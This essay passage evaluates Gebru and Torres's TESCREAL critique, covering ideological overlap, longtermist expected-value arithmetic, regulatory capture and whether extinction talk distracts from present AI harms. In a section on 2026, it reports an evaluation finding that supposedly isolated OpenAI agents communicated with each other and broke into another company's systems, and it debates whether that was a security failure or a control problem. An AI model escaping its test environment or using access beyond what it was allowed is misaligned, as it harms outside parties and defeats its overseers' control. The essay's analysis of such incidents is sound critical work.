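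Torres says that on a map of ideologies five feet across, accelerationism and longtermism would be about an inch apart. AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, would be about three feet from both. Some doomers also describe their views as close to accelerationism. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. Yudkowsky, too, started out as an accelerationist about AI.

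This is good evidence about Shear and Yudkowsky but weaker evidence about Andreessen. Torres relies mostly on Verdon for the cosmic side of accelerationism. In 2026 Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal in a swarm of habitats around the sun. That is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier claim that both men expect a very strange future very soon. If the later description is right, Andreessen is a poor example of someone who believes AI will bring paradise or doom.

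How far apart people are on the map also depends on what it shows. A map of what people want governments to do about AGI would put Yudkowsky and Andreessen at opposite edges. Torres, who according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, would be much closer to Yudkowsky. Torres's map helps explain where the ambition to build AGI came from, but it would be a bad guide to who will support a particular law.

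Torres and Brennan also disagree about what counts as extinction. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, and in Truthdig in 2025 accused Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. The disagreement is partly about whether a computer copy with someone's memories, personality and preferences is still that person, and therefore whether everyone in a world of uploaded humans has died. Brennan thinks a copy of themselves would still be them, and accepts that Torres may take the opposite view.

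### Guilt by association

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance anyone or settle other planets. Many people in technology, including many who build AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies.

In June 2024, at about the same time as Brennan's article, Torres published a "TESCREAL FAQ" and denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. The FAQ excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. Torres had already called effective altruism "a broad tent" in the essay on accelerationism. But this position is hard to reconcile with Torres's earlier Truthdig essay, which used a looser definition that included anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies.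 That definition would include someone who works on malaria and reads LessWrong.

The concession also makes the "EA" in the acronym largely redundant. If effective altruists belong to the bundle only when they are longtermists or care about AGI, the other letters already cover most of them, and "EA" mainly shows where longtermism came from.

### Thought experiments read as plans

Brennan also objects that Torres mistakes philosophical puzzles for policies. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck in the eye. Torres presents this argument as typical of an alienated way of thinking. Brennan replies that nobody will ever face the choice and that moral philosophy is full of equally repugnant cases.

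Brennan thinks the same of arguments that a minuscule chance of preventing extinction outweighs certain deaths today. Philosophers call this a "Pascal's mugging" and generally treat it as a paradox to escape. People who work on AI risk mostly expect dangerous AI well before 2100, so they do not need to appeal to a one-in-a-billion chance to justify their careers. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between helping present people and helping future people.

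However, Gebru recalled hearing the argument from tiny probabilities outside a seminar, as practical advice. More than a decade before the Truthdig event, someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that Thiel had given the keynote and urged people to work on AI. The person explained that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made stopping it the most important task, because so many people will live in the future. This account rests on her memory of a single conversation.

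Brennan concedes that Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of the conclusions of moral philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. They use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, but Brennan says they struggle to give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. A critic can reasonably worry about that without believing that anyone plans an atrocity.

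### Conspiracy and the missing cosmists

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes attacked the idea that the seven ideologies form one movement in June 2023, ten months before the paper came out. They called it a left-wing conspiracy theory about a cabal of Silicon Valley elites and said it combined mutually exclusive doctrines. They argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing and that Gebru and Torres ignore it. Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is a left-wing transhumanist. He and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

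Gebru and Torres rely largely on manifestos, grants and jobs that the people concerned have made public. A conspiracy needs secret coordination, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong term for most of their argument. One effective altruist who responded to the essay also thought the accusation unfair, because the overlaps between the ideologies are obvious, apart from cosmism.

The complaint that the doctrines are incompatible is stronger. An Extropian who trusts markets over governments and a longtermist who wants the state to ban a technology cannot both get their way. Torres answers that many longtermists are libertarians who make an exception for AGI and other dangerous technologies. That may describe Yudkowsky, but it doesn't describe Hughes, and people like him show that one can be a transhumanist without the politics Torres attributes to the group.

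Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, makes a simpler objection when he says, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism and jokes that dropping it would turn the acronym into REALEST. Torres can reply that the ideas have spread further than the name. Verdon says that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism", and many people who have never read Goertzel hope to upload their minds or settle the galaxy. But that makes cosmism a set of themes in other people's writing, and its place in the acronym depends mainly on Goertzel having helped popularise the term "AGI".

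### What would count as evidence of a bundle

Researchers could test for a shared worldview by asking staff at AI companies and comparable engineers elsewhere whether they want to enhance humans, upload minds and settle space, when they expect AGI, and how much weight they give to people in the far future. If Gebru and Torres are right, people who accept one of these ideas should be much more likely to accept the others, and staff at AI companies should accept more of them than the other engineers do.

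Existing community surveys could provide part of the answer. The research group Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, and LessWrong has surveyed its readers. These surveys can measure how many people belong to both groups, but they recruit from inside the communities and so can't show what a typical AI engineer believes. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, rightly asked Torres whether many people accept the whole package. He planned to put the question to readers of the futurist magazine Mindplex, who would be an even more selective sample.

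Journalists' estimates of how many AI researchers hold these views are too vague to fill the gap. Fortune (2022) reported that "a fair number" of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MIRI believed in effective altruism, or at least shared its view that AI is one of the most consequential technologies. Many people who work on AI would share that view without believing in effective altruism.

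Co-authorship records offer another test. If AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together, that would support the distance between them on Torres's map. It would not show that the safety researchers share a vision of the far future, since chemists also write mostly with other chemists. A stronger test would compare the seven groups' ties to one another with their ties to outsiders, such as academic philosophers or aid charities.

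A single research community might be easier to study than all seven ideologies together. Researchers can observe how it recruits people and decides what to believe without first settling whether its members subscribe to cosmism. According to the bibliography dblp, the issue of First Monday that contains the TESCREAL paper also includes an article by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on the "epistemic culture of AI safety".

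### The spread of the label

Truthdig reported that by June 2023 Andreessen had for a time described himself on Twitter as a "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". His profile is hard to interpret because people often adopt an opponent's insult as a joke, but at least he didn't mind the association. By then, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or looked into the word.

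Scholars and film-makers were still using the framework in 2026, and Torres has written an entry on it for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. This doesn't answer Lazar's complaint about the lack of serious engagement, since people can keep citing a term without testing it.

The label's meaning has also shifted away from the race to build AGI. A blog post from May (Third Bit, 2026) applies it to the ideas that dominate "the most politically active corner of the tech industry", after discussing the conservative writer George Gilder and the executives who funded campaigns against political correctness. The Washington Spectator had already used it in 2023 to explain Silicon Valley's turn to the right. This usage fits Andreessen and Thiel much better than it fits effective altruists who want the state to regulate AI.

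## What the pursuit of AGI and talk of extinction are said to do

Gebru and Torres make four claims about harm. These claims, like their remedy, depend very little on whether the seven ideologies form one movement. Three are about the systems that companies build on the way to AGI, and the fourth is about the effects of presenting the pursuit of AGI as a matter of safety.

### Systems with no defined task

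Gebru and Torres first claim that unscoped systems are unsafe because nobody can test them properly. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they say that no appropriate test could determine "what systems should and should not be used for".

Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". According to Globaia, users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Meta could have tested a tool for summarising papers on a few hundred papers, but it had no comparable test for a claim as open-ended as "and more".

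Galactica shows that Meta released a product before testing it properly, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Meta could have paid people to look for the failures that the public found within three days. A company can also take a general model, restrict it to one job, such as translating hospital leaflets, and test it at that job. But the argument does establish that good results on a thousand tasks give little assurance about the next one, and that a company selling a single product for every purpose can't list in advance where it will fail.

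A defined task doesn't make a system safe either. T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20, lists present harms that talk of an AI apocalypse supposedly distracts us from. Two of these harms involved systems with narrow, well-defined tasks. A false facial recognition match led to the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, and an algorithm "predicted" teenage pregnancy.

In Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), an interview for Scientific American, Gebru also called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that researchers skip elementary practices, such as documenting their work and keeping test data separate from training data. Researchers could correct these faults while still pursuing general systems.

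### What general systems did in 2026

The paper treats earlier attempts at AGI as largely failures, and Gebru told Gil Duran in his *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (November 2026) that "magical machine gods don't exist". But it is a mistake to treat general-purpose models as empty promises, because by then they had solved open problems in mathematics. One of them, Anthropic's Fable, helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the result is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

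This is also hard to reconcile with Gebru's view that language models are still "stochastic parrots", which produce fluent text without understanding it. She defended the phrase in October in an interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), arguing that users can't rely on a model's output even when it happens to be true. Unreliability matters less in mathematics, where anyone competent can check a counterexample, than when a patient takes a chatbot's advice and usually has no way to check it. Gebru's warning about reliability therefore holds up better than her account of what the models can do.

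The best support for the worry about testing also came the same year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and broken into another company's systems during an evaluation.

Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit weaknesses and then tested them without proper isolation, so the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She thinks people should ask why the testers failed to secure the environment, instead of talking about a model "escaping". This is a fair criticism, but OpenAI had not intended an attack on an outside company. People who fear losing control of AI worry about exactly this kind of case, in which a system pursues what its training rewarded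 by means its makers did not want. Wiener gave much the same warning in 1960. The incident probably involved both bad security and a real control problem.

### Data, labour and energy

Systems advertised as general need far larger models and datasets than tools built for one task. Gebru and Torres argue that this increases environmental harm, and that communities already suffering from the climate crisis bear a disproportionate share of it. They cite Luccioni and colleagues, who in 2023 measured the energy that models use in operation. Multi-purpose generative models used orders of magnitude more energy than task-specific ones on a range of tasks, even after allowing for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The comparison leaves out the energy needed to train many small models in place of one large one, but it is direct evidence for the claim about environmental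 harm.

Large datasets are also harder to inspect. Developers used LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images, to train image generators with millions of daily users. Its maintainers took it down in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

The paper's example of diverted resources is Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. In her interview with AI Now Institute, Gebru said that investors told such startups that Facebook had "solved it", and potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. She said people at OpenAI warned the startups that OpenAI would soon put them out of business, and that they would do better to supply it with data, for what she called "peanuts".

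Globaia cites evidence that the large models perform poorly in the languages Lesan handles. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, one of the researchers behind that evidence, co-founded Lesan, so an independent test would be useful. Still, it is plausible that exaggerated promises of a machine for everything drove out a useful product, though fear of extinction played no part.

### Human-like language and responsibility

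In 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's filters. The filters were a safety measure, but some of the workers said the labelling left them "mentally scarred". Gebru and Torres discuss these workers under the heading of human-like language, because a machine that seems to think for itself doesn't seem to depend on the work of thousands of people.

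Such language can also hide who is to blame. Gebru told The Markup that it lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". The paper mentions organisations that used chatbots for mental-health advice without telling users, lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had made up, and a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. In October, Gebru said she feared that when a chatbot said something dangerous to a child, the company would blame the chatbot.

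The lawyers are an odd example, since courts held them responsible and fined them. The Belgian case fits better because no human wrote the words. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general worry that organisations may overstate a system's independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. It adds that human-like framing may make imagined future machines more vivid and so feed fears about them, but researchers have not yet established this.

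### "Safety" and regulatory capture

The fourth claim is that companies use the language of safety to pose as guardians. According to a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they can call themselves "AI safety" organisations "safeguarding humanity's future" while they make unsafe products and centralise power. Some of the best evidence comes from funding records. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist grant-maker, was worried about AI risk and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Globaia. OpenAI later set off the commercial race.

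In 2026 Gebru extended this criticism by accusing AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On 29 September, President Trump and executives including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in an interview published as Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Gebru said that the companies market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and then lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She told The Paper that the signing was more like a performance.

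As she sees the tactic, an executive who tells the government that a model is frighteningly powerful also implies that the government would not want a rival to have it, and so should not obstruct the company building it. She told Duran that the "coded message" is that the machine will bring utopia if the good guys control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does.

Google's July 2026 proposal fits this account fairly well. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, write that it would have an industry-based body under a federal agency govern the most advanced AI. The body would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But Google would leave widely used, less capable systems under existing law, and most of the harms described in the paper came from such systems.

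The companies have not all lobbied in the same direction. StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show*, an automated summary of a podcast episode and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others fund a political group that opposes AI regulation, while Anthropic funds one more favourable to it. Anthropic is also the company more closely associated with warnings of catastrophe. Gebru could reply that Anthropic wants rules that suit it. But if supporting and opposing regulation both count as capture, any lobbying on regulation would fit the charge. She would need to show which rules a company asked for and whether they weakened its liability.

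OpenAI disclosed the July break-in to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This further complicates the critique, because in this case concern about models leaving their test environment gave regulators information they could use to hold the company to account.

Gebru also distrusts the evaluators. She says that METR gets funding from effective altruists such as Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that its staff share a social circle with the people they assess. She wants experienced cybersecurity experts to audit the companies instead. Shared funding is a good reason to want a second auditor, although METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

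### The longtermist arithmetic

The longtermist calculation that alarms Torres works for even smaller changes in risk if one uses a larger estimate from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital lives. Suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁴⁰. In expectation it then saves a vast number of lives:

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives.

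That is more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. A programme certain to save a million people would be worth a trillionth as much.

Nobody can detect a change of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the chance of anything, or tell whether a given grant lowers or raises the risk by that amount. If the grant raises the risk, the same calculation gives a loss of 10¹⁸ lives. The supposedly overwhelming moral reason to make the grant therefore rests on a guess about whether it helps or harms.

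Globaia also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as writing that "we may simply ignore" the effects of an action in the first hundred or even thousand years. In their 2019 paper, they make the softer claim that we can "in the first instance often" do so, but this still gives the present very little weight.

Concern about extinction doesn't need any of these numbers. About 8 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths:

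8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000.

This reply doesn't depend on digital minds or on any view about the value of the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued similarly about public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), holding that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. But if the calculation includes only present people, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁴⁰ is worth practically nothing, so anyone who relies on this reply needs evidence that the risk is substantial and can be reduced. The dispute is then about machines and institutions rather than the ancestry of longtermism.

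Longtermists have answered Torres. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), a reply to Torres's earlier essays, argues that longtermism is compatible with constraints against harming people and that preventing catastrophes also protects people alive today. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) likewise rejects doing harm to improve the long-run future.

These replies refute the idea that longtermists are committed to atrocities, but they don't fully answer Torres's fear about what a sincere believer might do. Longtermists have to add a constraint against harm separately, because it doesn't follow from the multiplication, which will always give them a reason to drop it. Greater doubt about tiny probabilities would be a better safeguard, because it would stop the huge numbers from arising.

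### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The charge critics repeat most often is that talk of extinction distracts from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". The TESCREAL paper gives the example of Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He told her that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

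Tegmark and Musk were ranking problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a separate question, whether people who hear such warnings come to care less about everything else. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms to society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much the participants worried about different dangers.

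The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. If talk of extinction simply distracted individual readers, an experiment of this size should have detected the effect.

Reading a few headlines is not the same as living through years of news coverage. More importantly, a person can add a new fear without giving up an old one, whereas a foundation's budget and a legislature's time are limited. Hoes was suitably modest in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and advises readers to assume in general that claims of distraction are false.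 The experiments don't support that advice for funding, lobbying or research agendas, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

A smaller study suggests that talk of extinction is a rather poor way to capture the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between an abstract catastrophe and their own lives. The researchers wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public, so they had no interest in playing down AI risk.

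Evidence about institutions is much thinner. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. The report also argues that treating AGI as destiny places it above democratic governance and corporate accountability. The sum shows that concern about advanced AI can attract substantial funding. Showing that this funding was diverted from research on biased algorithms would require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. A funder with effective altruist priorities might have spent it on malaria or pandemics instead.

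*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies this kind of test to the whole argument. For each supposed effect, such as greater hype and investment, it examines whether the effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms. The causal link is often doubtful. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and faster development may then have made more people worry about extinction. The paper also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that OpenAI's restrictive agreements seem to have discouraged discussion of all kinds of harm. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't replace records of how ministers and research councils chose their priorities.

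### Concern from outside the seven groups

Many people who now worry about extinction have no history in the bundle. Hinton and Bengio are the best known, and Gebru herself said that they long had no part in it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, hardly a friend of technology billionaires, hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. (It did not mention extinction.)

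Researchers are divided, but many are worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One respondent complained that people rule such risks out as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to Gebru's position.

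Gebru and Torres can reply that the ideas have spread. Tegmark sat on Sanders's panel, and in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treat the event as another step in the senator's "descent into doomerism". In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace von der Leyen's words to a statement from the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded. They also note that the Commission later chose Bengio to chair one of its working groups on rules for AI. These links are good evidence that the movement has influence.

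But a politician can accept an argument from Tegmark without wanting to upload her mind, just as she can accept climate science from a researcher whose politics she dislikes. The spread of concern therefore weakens the part of the critique that attributes fear of extinction to a posthuman ideology or a company's wish to sell its product, since Sanders has neither motive. It doesn't answer the criticism of OpenAI over the Kenyan workers' pay or of Meta over Galactica.
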